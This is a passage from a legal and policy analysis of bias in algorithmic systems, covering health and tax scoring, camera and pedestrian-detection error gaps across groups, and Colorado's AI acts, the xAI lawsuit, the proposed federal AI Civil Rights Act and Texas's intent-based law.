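Even at full strength, the rule was poorly matched to this flaw, because it requires hospitals to search for tools by their inputs, and the problem with the cost score was its target. The score used age and sex, so a careful hospital would have had to list it and could then have tested it for racial bias. A hospital that looked only for tools using race would have missed it. A model that used only past bills and diagnoses could have the same bias. The general ban on discriminating through tools would still apply to that model, but nothing would require the hospital to look for the problem.

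Patients with disabilities are in a somewhat better position. A patient who uses a wheelchair and often cannot get to a clinic may also cost less than her illness would suggest, so the score would rank her too low. Like the student with nystagmus, she could ask for a reasonable change under Section 504.

### A taxpayer against a federal agency

Title VI covers recipients of federal money, so it does not bind the IRS, which is part of the government that provides the money. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), Spanish-speaking applicants for Social Security benefits complained that the government sent them notices and forms in English. The Second Circuit held that Title VI did not cover a programme the federal government ran directly. If a state tax department with a federal grant used the IRS's selection system, Title VI would apply to the state, but a taxpayer would still have to prove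 intentional discrimination.

Congress closed this gap for disability in 1978, when it extended Section 504 to programmes that federal agencies conduct themselves. A blind taxpayer can therefore ask a court to order the IRS to communicate about an audit in a form he can use, although he cannot win damages. Section 1557 also covers federal agencies' own health programmes. Congress has passed no equivalent statute to protect Black taxpayers from racial discrimination by the IRS.

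She is left with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which applies to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment and requires proof of discriminatory purpose. Such a purpose would be very hard to prove because the selection system does not use race and the IRS does not record it.

Tax procedure adds obstacles. Federal law generally bars lawsuits that try to stop the IRS from assessing or collecting a tax. A taxpayer can challenge the result of an audit in the Tax Court, but that court normally considers only whether she owes the money, not why the IRS picked her. If she claimed a child she was not entitled to claim, she will lose, even if the IRS did not audit a business owner who owed five times as much.

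### Whether voluntary correction is enough

Someone who thinks the law need not reach these systems can point to how quickly both organisations responded. The developer confirmed the problem on its own data and helped to cut the measured bias by 84% before the study was published. The IRS acknowledged the gap within months and announced changes before the end of the year. Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed a few weeks after the tax study came out, is still undecided. A developer that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to refuse outside researchers and to run its tests through its lawyers, as Workday did. In both cases the fairer target served the organisation's stated purpose better, so the organisation had its own reason to change.

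All of this came after outsiders had found the flaw, and they found it only because they had exceptional access to data. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, target and results, and the patients' medical records. They describe this access as rare, since researchers must usually study such products from the outside. A patient sees none of it and may not even know that she has a score. The usual quality check would not have revealed the bias, because it measured how well the score predicted cost.

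Access to tax data depended on politics. Stanford HAI (2023), a university research institute, explains that the question had been hard to study because tax returns are private and audit selection is secret. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equitably, and Treasury economists then worked with the Stanford team on anonymised returns. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so the Treasury would now need another reason to cooperate with a similar study.

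The tax score is also more expensive to correct than the hospital score. Changing the hospital score meant retraining a model on data the developer already had, while changing the tax score properly means replacing $23 audits with $370 ones. The IRS has so far taken cheaper steps, reducing the number of audits, adjusting one input and testing other models. Organisations are less likely to correct themselves voluntarily when the correction is expensive, so a legal duty matters most in those cases.

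The evidence suggests that these corrections depended on luck and access. Two published successes are weak evidence of how often such flaws go unnoticed, because only the biases that someone finds can be written up. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that predicting cost was the normal approach across the industry, including at non-profit hospitals and government agencies. One developer's cooperation did not oblige the others to check their scores.

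A right to sue would not have solved this by itself. A patient who does not know her score cannot bring a plausible complaint about it, so she may never reach discovery. A duty to test suits the problem better, because it falls on the organisations that hold the data and applies even if no victim notices the flaw. The 2024 health rule came closest to such a duty, but it made organisations look for the wrong feature and applied only to health care. State officials can also demand information without a lawsuit. In August 2022, California's attorney general wrote to the heads of 30 hospitals to ask which decision tools they used and what they had done to check them for racial bias. A state official who asked the IRS the same questions would have little hope of an answer, and the most effective pressure on the agency has come from a Senate committee.

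## Cameras in products and services that see some people less well

The health and tax scores informed decisions, such as who got a nurse or an audit, but many camera systems make no formal decision about anyone. A phone checks its owner's face, a car detects people in the road and an app sorts photographs. These are all examples of human-centric computer vision, which detects, recognises or classifies people in images, and any of them may work worse for some people than for others.

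Alice Xiang (2022), in *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”*, uses "mis-seen" to describe people whom a system fails to detect, confuses with someone else or labels wrongly. Xiang is head of AI ethics at Sony. She knows the engineering well, but her employer makes cameras and so has an interest in the rules she discusses.

### Four harms

Poorer service is the mildest of Xiang's four harms. Florida introduced a face check for people claiming unemployment benefits. Anyone who failed had to wait two to six hours for a video call with the company running the check. Xiang reports concerns that the software worked worse for some groups but gives no error rates, so the example is better evidence of the delay a failed check causes than of which groups fail more often.

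Her second harm is a security failure, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's sister. The third is misallocation, where someone loses a good or an opportunity because of an error. The most serious case is a wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's. The fourth is demeaning representation, as when Google's photo app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

### Pedestrian detection and skin tone

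A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill. Its detection software draws a box around each person it finds in an image, and researchers compare that box with one drawn by a human:

overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the software draws a box of the same size 25 pixels to the left. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the overlap score is 15,000 / 25,000, or 0.6. That counts as finding the person under the usual standard of 0.5, but not under a stricter standard of 0.75.

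*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detection models on street scenes from New York and the San Francisco area. It measured average precision, which falls when a model misses people or reports people who are not there. Under a strict standard, which requires the box a model draws to match the person closely, average precision was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. Under the usual, looser standard, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The models therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around people with darker skin. For automatic braking, finding the person probably matters more than the exact edges of the box.

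The test set was also small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. By the researchers' cautious estimate, confirming a gap of 5 percentage points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Their attempt at a remedy is encouraging, though. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues made errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much during training. One model's strict precision then rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people.

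Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images. In the first version of the study, the detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned and 31.1% of lighter-skinned pedestrians. Two detectors, with gaps of 31 and 28 percentage points, accounted for almost all of the difference. The other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a point.

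King's College London publicised that version under the headline *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. In a later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap by skin tone fell to 0.44 points and was not statistically significant. The later figure deserves more weight than the headline. The number of labelled people had not changed, so the gap probably shrank because the researchers ran or scored the two outlying detectors differently.

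### Children, and the newer tests

The result for children barely changed, with the detectors missing them more often than adults by 19.67 percentage points in the first version and 20.14 in the second. Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults to check that the small number of children had not distorted this result, and the gap remained. Women fared about one point worse than men overall, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the gap was wider at night.

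Body size is the most likely cause. A child 1.1 metres tall who is 20 metres away appears the same size to a camera as an adult of 1.76 metres who is 32 metres away, and detectors often miss small figures. *ICON²* (2023) gives a way to separate such factors from a difference between groups. Knowing the cause helps engineers fix the problem, but a child the detector misses is in the same danger whatever the cause.

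*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The eight detectors it tested tended to miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. The most accurate detector also had the smallest gaps between the groups compared.

Some researchers now want language models to make driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, changing only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the text did not mention sex, 61% for a woman and 10% for someone "paralysed". GPT-4o, a much larger model, nearly always stopped. The paper also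 cites American research on human drivers, in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for a car to stop.

Because only the description changed, the trait itself must have caused the difference. That is much closer to disparate treatment than a faulty detector is. But most of the models were small, and a written test is very different from testing a working car.

The detection studies are similarly limited because they test public research models on single photographs. A carmaker can use video, and often radar or laser sensors, to detect someone missed in one image, so the studies' miss rates don't measure how often real cars fail to stop. The King's researchers asked manufacturers to publish how their own systems perform.

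### Who decided, and what was denied

A sectoral statute usually requires an organisation that made a covered decision and a person who lost something because of it, and these examples rarely have both.

| Example | Who acted | Sector | What the person lost | Obstacle in federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check for benefits | Florida and its contractor | Public benefits | Hours of waiting, perhaps prompt payment | Private suits under Title VI require intent |
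| Phone that opens for a relative | The phone's maker | Consumer products | Privacy | No discrimination statute on how well products work |
| Gorilla label | Google | Online services | Dignity | Section 1981 requires intent and concerns contracts |
| Car that misses a child | The carmaker or operator | Roads | Safety | No sectoral statute protects pedestrians from private cars |

Only the first example has an obvious defendant. In the other three, nobody refused the person a job, a home or a loan, and the pedestrian is not even a customer of the company whose car failed to detect her.

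Children would struggle to win an age discrimination claim even if a statute covered roads, because the law seldom protects them as a group. The employment age statute protects only people aged 40 and over. The credit Act covers age but excludes people too young to make a contract, and the Fair Housing Act protects families with children only in housing. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects people of every age, but only in programmes that receive federal money, and it allows distinctions based on reasonable factors other than age. A city running a driverless bus with a federal grant could argue that body size is such a factor.

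Xiang imagines a day on which a woman's phone does not recognise her, and neither do the ticket gate at the station, the payment system in a café or the door of her office. When she works late, the lights go out because the sensors do not detect her. Only the failures at the office clearly fall within a covered sector, since Title VII applies to working conditions. The transport authority probably takes federal money, but she would have to prove intentional discrimination. The café comes under Title II because it serves food, but it is unsettled whether that title covers unintended effects.

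Xiang accepts that nobody is likely to have a day this bad, but she argues that minor failures add up, and that someone who meets them everywhere is living as a second-class citizen even if no single failure would justify a lawsuit.

### Product liability and other substitutes

Product liability law works best for the pedestrian. It generally covers physical injury and property damage, and bystanders as well as buyers can sue, but only after the harm has occurred. An injured child would not have to prove that the car detects adults better. In many states, she would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the car safer. Comparisons between detectors could help her do that. In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, the best detector missed 28% of children and the worst missed 61%.

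Xiang expects product liability to help little for products other than vehicles. A failed face check or an offensive label rarely injures anyone physically. A product that works very well for most people may not count as unreasonably dangerous, even if it works badly for a minority. The industry also has no agreed accuracy standard for a court to apply, least of all for separate demographic groups.

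Negligence law could cover more kinds of careless conduct, but the victim must show that the harm was foreseeable, which is often difficult with AI errors. Foreseeability would be easier to show for children in the road, because several published studies now describe the problem. But negligence law usually does not compensate people for lost time or money alone, so it would do little for the benefit claimants in Florida. A company can also argue that it had a good reason not to test for bias, because privacy law discourages it from collecting the data.

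A buyer whose phone never recognises her face might get some of her money back under the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, though the seller could reply that her passcode still works. Sellers can often disclaim this warranty, and it doesn't cover people who bought nothing, such as pedestrians or benefit claimants. Xiang suggests suing for false advertising if a company advertised its software as unbiased. She cites the federal Lanham Act, but only businesses can sue under it, so a consumer would need a state law. As she says, companies would probably respond by not advertising their software as unbiased.

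Disability law helps much more when the camera is part of a service than when it is part of a product. A Florida claimant whose facial paralysis prevents the software from recognizing him could ask the state for another way to prove his identity, but the Americans with Disabilities Act does not generally require a shop to stock a phone that works for him. A wheelchair user could invoke the Act as a passenger in a driverless taxi, but would have a much weaker claim as a pedestrian in front of it.

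### Seen without consent

Some privacy laws treat being "seen" without consent as a harm in itself. Xiang uses "seen" to mean that a company has collected and processed someone's image to develop a vision system. The clearest example is the Illinois biometric law that shoppers have used against Home Depot. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation of that law without showing any further injury. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under the same law about software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. The users did not have to show that Facebook had misidentified them.

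When a camera misidentifies someone or fails to detect them, they have a legal claim only if the error leads to a separate harm that the law recognises. Williams therefore sued over his arrest and the denial of a public service rather than over the false match itself.

This difference gives companies a reason to leave bias alone, because collecting images of faces to correct it may expose them to a large privacy claim, while ignoring it often exposes them to none. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to help developers make face recognition fairer. It used photographs from Flickr whose licences allowed reuse, but the people in them had not agreed to it. Some of those people sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to improve their own software. IBM gave up its face recognition business, partly because of the controversy. Lucy Satheesan's test of Proctorio's exam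 software also relied on Flickr photographs, and Xiang notes that the people in those had not consented either.

Xiang considers the argument that anti-discrimination law already covers the decisions that matter most. She accepts that limiting the law to certain sectors may be reasonable for human conduct, but thinks it suits algorithms badly. A prejudiced shop assistant can mistreat only the customers she meets, whereas a developer can sell one face model for use in phones, tills and doors, and everyone it fails will meet the same failure repeatedly. The developer may not know which sector the model will be used in. Amazon, for example, sells general face-analysis tools that a customer could use to pick a profile picture or to watch a classroom.

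Reuse can also spread the benefits of a sectoral law. If one of the developer's customers is an employer worried about Title VII, the developer may correct the model for everybody, though this depends on the employer asking for test results. Xiang's argument is strongest for software built only for cars or photo apps, because it has no such customer.

### A right against being mis-seen

Xiang therefore proposes a right that would apply to a technology instead of a sector. It could guarantee everyone a minimum level of performance, or it could forbid a system to perform much worse for one group, whatever the developer intended. The second version amounts to disparate-impact liability for all human-centric computer vision. Either individuals or a government agency could enforce the right. An agency would need funding for audits, because a person whose phone fails cannot tell whether it is biased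 or works badly for everyone. Individuals would need companies to publish error rates for each group, or at least to explain where their data came from and how they tested the product.

She does not say how large a gap would break the law, and any simple threshold would cause problems. Suppose new software cuts the share of adults whom a car fails to detect from 20% to 10%, and the share of children from 40% to 30%. Both groups are safer and the gap is still 20 percentage points, but children go from being twice as likely as adults to be missed to three times as likely, so a rule based on ratios would penalise the improvement.

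If a phone maker loosens its face-recognition match so that fewer women are locked out of their phones, more of their sisters will be able to unlock them. The law would have to specify which error matters for which product. A minimum accuracy standard for every group, combined with a duty to adopt a better model if one is available, seems more workable than a fixed limit on the gap between groups.

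Anyone enforcing the right would also need test images labelled with the traits of the people in them. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of such labels as a key obstacle. They labelled the faces in 16,256 images by apparent ethnicity and sex, and found that detection was notably worse for Black people. Leaving Black faces out of the training data widened the gaps more than leaving out any other group.

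Xiang warns that if researchers label faces by appearance and discard every face on which the labellers disagree, they may exclude many multiracial, transgender and non-binary people. Disability is even harder to account for. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a new set of images of people with mobility aids, reports that few existing datasets have categories for wheelchair or cane users.

Xiang's most modest suggestion is to let companies collect demographic data solely for audits. She also discusses looser privacy rules for images used in development, but prefers other solutions because people would lose control over what their images are used to build. The conflict with privacy is probably easier to solve for testing than for training. A model may need millions of images to learn from, but testing it on a few thousand paid volunteers who consent and report their own demographics could reveal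 a large gap in accuracy between groups. Correcting that gap might still take far more images.

Liability might also lead companies to withdraw useful products. Google dealt with the gorilla label by stopping its app from using the word. Twitter abandoned its automatic picture-cropping software after tests found that it favoured white faces. Users lost little in either case. But if a carmaker removed automatic braking because it worked less well for children, children would be in more danger. A defence like the one in Title VII would reduce that risk, because the carmaker could keep the braking until a better version existed.

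For some systems, accuracy is the wrong aim. Software that guesses emotions has no reliable answers to learn from, because someone may smile while feeling miserable. Greater accuracy can also make surveillance more harmful. Xiang mentions the Chinese government's tracking of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, who would be worse off if the cameras recognised them perfectly. She sets aside the question of which uses to ban, but a legislature would have to answer it before creating a right to accurate recognition. Otherwise, that right would require police and shops to improve systems that many people want them to switch off.

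## Colorado's AI law and the federal bill to widen coverage

American legislators have so far preferred to list the decisions a law covers rather than create a right like Xiang's, which would apply wherever companies use a given technology. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination, and two years later it replaced that law with a much weaker one. A bill in Congress has a longer list, which includes decisions in shops and policing.

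### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as an unlawful difference in treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected trait. The traits included race, sex, age, disability, reproductive health and limited English. The duty applied only to a "consequential decision", meaning one with a significant effect on whether someone gets any of the following, or on what terms:

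- education
- employment
- financial or lending services
- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

A developer (the company that builds or substantially modifies a system) had to tell its customers what the system was for, what kinds of data it was trained on, how the company had tested it for discrimination and what risks remained. A deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people) had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year and notify people before using it to help make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Both had 90 days to tell the state attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt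 from the programme and the assessments under certain conditions. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

The act went beyond federal law. Its eight areas included insurance, where no federal statute specifically bans racial discrimination, and government services, whether or not they received federal money. It covered unintended effects in all eight areas and for every listed trait. If exam software repeatedly flagged a Black student because it couldn't detect her face, and she lost her place on her course as a result, the attorney general could have acted without proving intent, which a private suit under Title VI requires.

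The annual assessment was probably the most valuable addition, because it made the organisations that already held the data look for flaws like those in the health and tax scores. The act's main weakness was the word "unlawful", which let a company argue that a disparity did not count if no other statute prohibited it.

The law's list of consequential decisions did not include shop security. A customer whom Rite Aid turned away before she collected her medicine could have argued that the company had denied her health care, but a customer turned away from a clothing shop could not. The legislature was evidently wary of face recognition, because it placed no restrictions on other means of detecting fraud and crime. That caution made no difference in most shops, because throwing someone out was not a consequential decision.

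The act's application to policing was also doubtful. An arrest is not obviously the denial of an "essential government service", although Robert Williams made a similar argument under Michigan law. The act did not cover phones that fail to recognise their owners or cars that fail to detect pedestrians, because neither failure involves a decision on the act's list.

### Two delays and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite "reservations" about its effect on the industry. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. According to xAI's complaint, Polis and the attorney general, Philip Weiser, asked the legislature in May 2025 to delay it until 2027. Weiser later called the act "really problematic". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that legislators could agree on little except a new effective date of June 30, 2026.

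xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. Its chatbot, Grok, can screen CVs and process mortgage documents, so the company expected the act to cover it, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side on April 24. Proskauer, a law firm, says this appears to be the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's executive order on such laws in December 2025.

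Weiser agreed to a pause, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). Colorado has therefore not yet had to answer the arguments in court.

### The equal-protection arguments

The 2024 act did not count a company's use of AI as discrimination if its sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado was exempting discrimination it favoured from its ban.

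The exemption is narrower than that suggests. It would cover an employer that used AI to find more applicants at historically Black colleges, but not one that added points to Black applicants' scores, which Title VII would forbid anyway. A court might still object that the state was approving some racial distinctions by private companies because of the companies' motive, especially since the Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of measures meant to remedy past discrimination by society at large.

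The Justice Department (2026) argues more broadly that requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities is itself unconstitutional. In a passage that the Clearinghouse reproduces, the department predicts that deployers will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

Some companies might well do that, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' exam results. But the act prohibited only unlawful disparities, so a company could try to justify its system. A company can also reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. The developer of the hospital score did this in its prototype by changing what the software predicted.

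If the department wins on this argument, the effects will reach far beyond Colorado and AI. Title VII would also be at risk, because the disparate-impact rules that Congress wrote in 1991 put the same pressure on employers. Justice Scalia raised that problem in *Ricci*, and the Supreme Court has never resolved it.

### The free-speech argument

xAI contends that Grok's answers are speech, and that the act would have forced the company to retrain Grok to express Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. Baker Botts, another law firm, identifies the two main precedents. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

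These cases apply better to a chatbot that discusses politics than to a system that ranks tenants. People often use words to discriminate, and the law can still prohibit it. The Supreme Court observed in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech.

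The act's wording also weakens xAI's case. A developer's duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so xAI could have avoided much of that duty by not selling Grok for hiring or lending. Its objection to the disclosure rules is stronger. xAI would have had to publish a statement on how it managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination, a concept it regards as political. The act excluded any obligation that infringed free speech, but a company could not tell from that clause which obligations to ignore.

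xAI makes two further arguments. It says that the act regulated business outside Colorado, since it protected Colorado residents wherever the AI was running, and that terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague. The first became harder to win after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions in other states.

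### Notice and review instead of prevention

Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It omits the earlier act's duty of care, its annual assessments and the term "algorithmic discrimination".

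Suppose a landlord in Denver refuses a tenant because of a score like SafeRent's. Under the new act, the landlord must have displayed a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days, it must explain in plain language what part the score played, and tell her how to find out the product's name, its developer and the kinds of data it uses. She can correct wrong data but not the score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who can reverse the decision and "does not default to the system output".

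That review might have helped Mary Louis, who could not appeal her score. But a landlord has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and nobody has to check whether using the score leads to Black tenants being rejected more often than white ones. A tenant could receive every notice the act requires without learning that the software is biased.

The legislature removed legal services from the list, which now has seven areas. Employment now means only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which probably excludes most couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The act expressly excludes advertising, so it would not cover Meta's delivery of insurance or college ads. It also excludes technology for fraud prevention, including identity verification, so it probably would not cover face checks of benefit claimants like Florida's.

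Holland & Knight (2026) describes new accommodations for health care, insurers, lenders and education. A hospital using a score like Optum's would usually only have to tell patients in general terms that it uses advanced technologies. Insurers automatically count as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute, which bans unfair discrimination through algorithms and outside consumer data. That statute is one of the few American laws that directly address the insurance gap.

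The replacement is more useful to plaintiffs than the original in one respect, because it confirms that both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for a consequential decision that AI materially influenced. Workday and SafeRent both argued that such laws did not cover vendors. The replacement requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither a developer nor a deployer can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. Holland & Knight says this change should prompt an immediate review of vendor contracts.

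The act creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review rules. His department is responsible for overseeing every employer, landlord, lender and public agency in Colorado that uses the software. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

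### The case in December 2026

The suspension also covers the replacement act. Under the order of April 27, Weiser may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to make that request. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that a hearing on the draft rules would take place on October 26. The act requires Weiser to adopt the rules by January 1, 2027.

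The court's docket showed no such request by mid-November. The new act will therefore probably take effect before Weiser can enforce it. Because the order's protection depends on when a violation occurs, he could not later punish companies for what they did in the meantime. A tenant or job applicant can still sue under the state's older anti-discrimination laws, since the order restrains only Weiser.

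The replacement law drops the duty to prevent disparities and the diversity exemption, which were most of what xAI and the Justice Department attacked on equal-protection grounds. xAI may amend its complaint. It could still object to having to tell customers about known harmful uses and training data, but courts are generally more willing to let a state require factual information about a product than statements on a contested subject.

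### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in Congress in December 2025. Markey had introduced an earlier version in 2024. The bill covers all the areas on Colorado's 2024 list and adds several others:

- utilities, including electricity, water, internet access and public transport
- criminal justice, including police investigations, watchlists, bail and sentencing
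- elections
- identity verification and fraud prevention in connection with government services
- public accommodations, which it defines to include any business that offers goods or services to the public, as well as roads and footpaths

The bill also defines the familiar areas more broadly, so that employment includes independent contractors and education expressly includes exam proctoring. It covers algorithms that affect who sees information relevant to a decision in a covered area, so it could reach ads for insurance and colleges. It would also let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) add other areas with comparable effects on people's lives.

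The bill's standard is close to Title VII's. It would bar companies from using an algorithm in a way that causes or contributes to an unjustified disparate impact. To justify a disparate impact, a company would have to show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, and it would still lose if an alternative served that purpose with less harm. Unlike Title VII, the bill presumes that an algorithm is a single practice, so a plaintiff would not have to identify which input caused the disparity.

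Before releasing a system, a developer would have to consider whether harm was plausible and, if so, pay an independent auditor to evaluate it. Deployers would have to review their systems each year and hire an auditor if they found harm. The FTC would receive the reports, and the public would get summaries. This would make it harder for companies to keep test results confidential, as Workday did.

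The FTC, state attorneys general and injured people could enforce the bill. An individual could win three times her losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a company could not use its standard contract to force her into arbitration. Her right to sue would matter a great deal now because the FTC has given up disparate-impact claims.

Of these measures, only the bill would clearly give most of the people in the earlier cases a claim, but it is also the least likely to become law soon. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it as of December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both pass it first. Its exemption for widening pools of applicants and customers is much like Colorado's, so it would face the same equal-protection arguments.

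### Texas and the requirement of intent

Texas went in the opposite direction. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. An earlier draft had included duties of care and impact assessments, as Colorado's 2024 act did.

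Unlike Colorado's act, the Texas act names no sectors. It applies only to discrimination that already violates state or federal law, so it adds no sector to those already covered. Texas is one of the five states without a general public accommodations law. If a Houston shop deliberately set its software to flag Black customers, the attorney general could act on the basis that this violated Section 1981, but if the shop targeted women, there might be no underlying violation to act on.

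The Texas act adds a public enforcer with power over developers as well as deployers. That power could matter when a vendor deliberately builds a discriminatory tool, like the one Judge Lin imagined in the Workday case. The act does not address the ordinary case, in which a system unintentionally works badly for one group.

| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | Federal bill | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
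| Areas covered | Eight | Seven | Twelve, and the FTC could add more | None beyond existing law |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice, explanation and human review | No unjustified disparate impact; testing | No intentional unlawful discrimination |
| Shop security | No | No | Yes | Only if existing law covers it |
| Policing | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Only if existing law covers it |
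| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Injured people, the FTC and state attorneys general | Attorney general |
| Position in December 2026 | Replaced without enforcement | Due on January 1, 2027; enforcement suspended | Not passed | In force |

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. In the order, Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

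Whether that claim is true depends on what the system predicts. If a score overstates the risk that voucher holders will not pay rent, correcting the error makes the score more accurate. But if one group does default more often, removing the whole disparity could make predictions less accurate. The 2024 act did not necessarily require removing all of it, since the act covered only unlawful disparities.

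Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it by itself. The order asked for draft legislation to replace conflicting state AI laws with a national policy, and the administration published its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees the intervention in xAI's case as part of the same policy.

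Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has continued to seek limits on those laws through its agencies. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after Polis signed the ban's replacement.

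States have kept passing AI laws, though some of the new duties are modest. Connecticut's act, for example, has required employers since October 2026 to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills.

### What each design would do for a shopper

If a guard threw out one of the 50 innocent Black shoppers in the Rite Aid example after a false match, neither Colorado act would give her a new claim. A legislature could help her by adding shops to a list of what a law covers, covering all commerce, or regulating face recognition wherever anyone uses it.

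Adding shops to a list of covered businesses is the most direct approach. Under the federal bill, she could sue without proving intent, and the shop would have to justify an error rate five times as high for people like her. If all 50 won the minimum award, the shop would owe $750,000, which gives it a strong reason to test the software before buying it. With a list, companies also know in advance which systems to check. The drawback is that legislators have to anticipate the problem, and both Congress in 1964 and Colorado in 2024 left most shops out.

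A law against unjustified disparate impact in all commerce would give her the same claim without having to list shops specifically. California's Unruh Act has much of that breadth, but generally requires intentional discrimination. A disparate-impact law that broad might also require a music service to justify recommending different albums to Black and white listeners. The law could be limited to significant harms, but companies would then have to wait for judges to decide what counts as significant. It would also do little for Robert Williams, because policing is not commerce.

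The third design could set a maximum false match rate for every group, whoever uses the software. If that brought the rate for Black shoppers down to the rate for white shoppers, the guard would probably not have stopped her. The same rule would protect suspects in Detroit. But software that passes a laboratory test can still fail with a shop's blurred pictures and oversized watchlist. Each technology would also need its own rule, since a limit on false matches would not fix a hospital score that accurately predicts the wrong thing. And unless the rule let her sue, she would get nothing if the guard stopped her anyway.

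For someone already harmed, the longer list is the best of the three if it comes with a right to sue. A limit on error rates would prevent more of the harm. The two could work together, because tests done to meet the limit would supply evidence for a lawsuit. The federal bill requires tests but sets no maximum error rate.

States could help her sooner by amending their ordinary civil rights laws. New Jersey's December 2025 rules already apply disparate impact to public accommodations, whether the decision comes from a guard or a camera. A federal law that overrode only state AI laws would probably leave such rules in place. She would still need the shop's error rates to prove her case, but an ordinary civil rights law does not usually require the shop to measure them.
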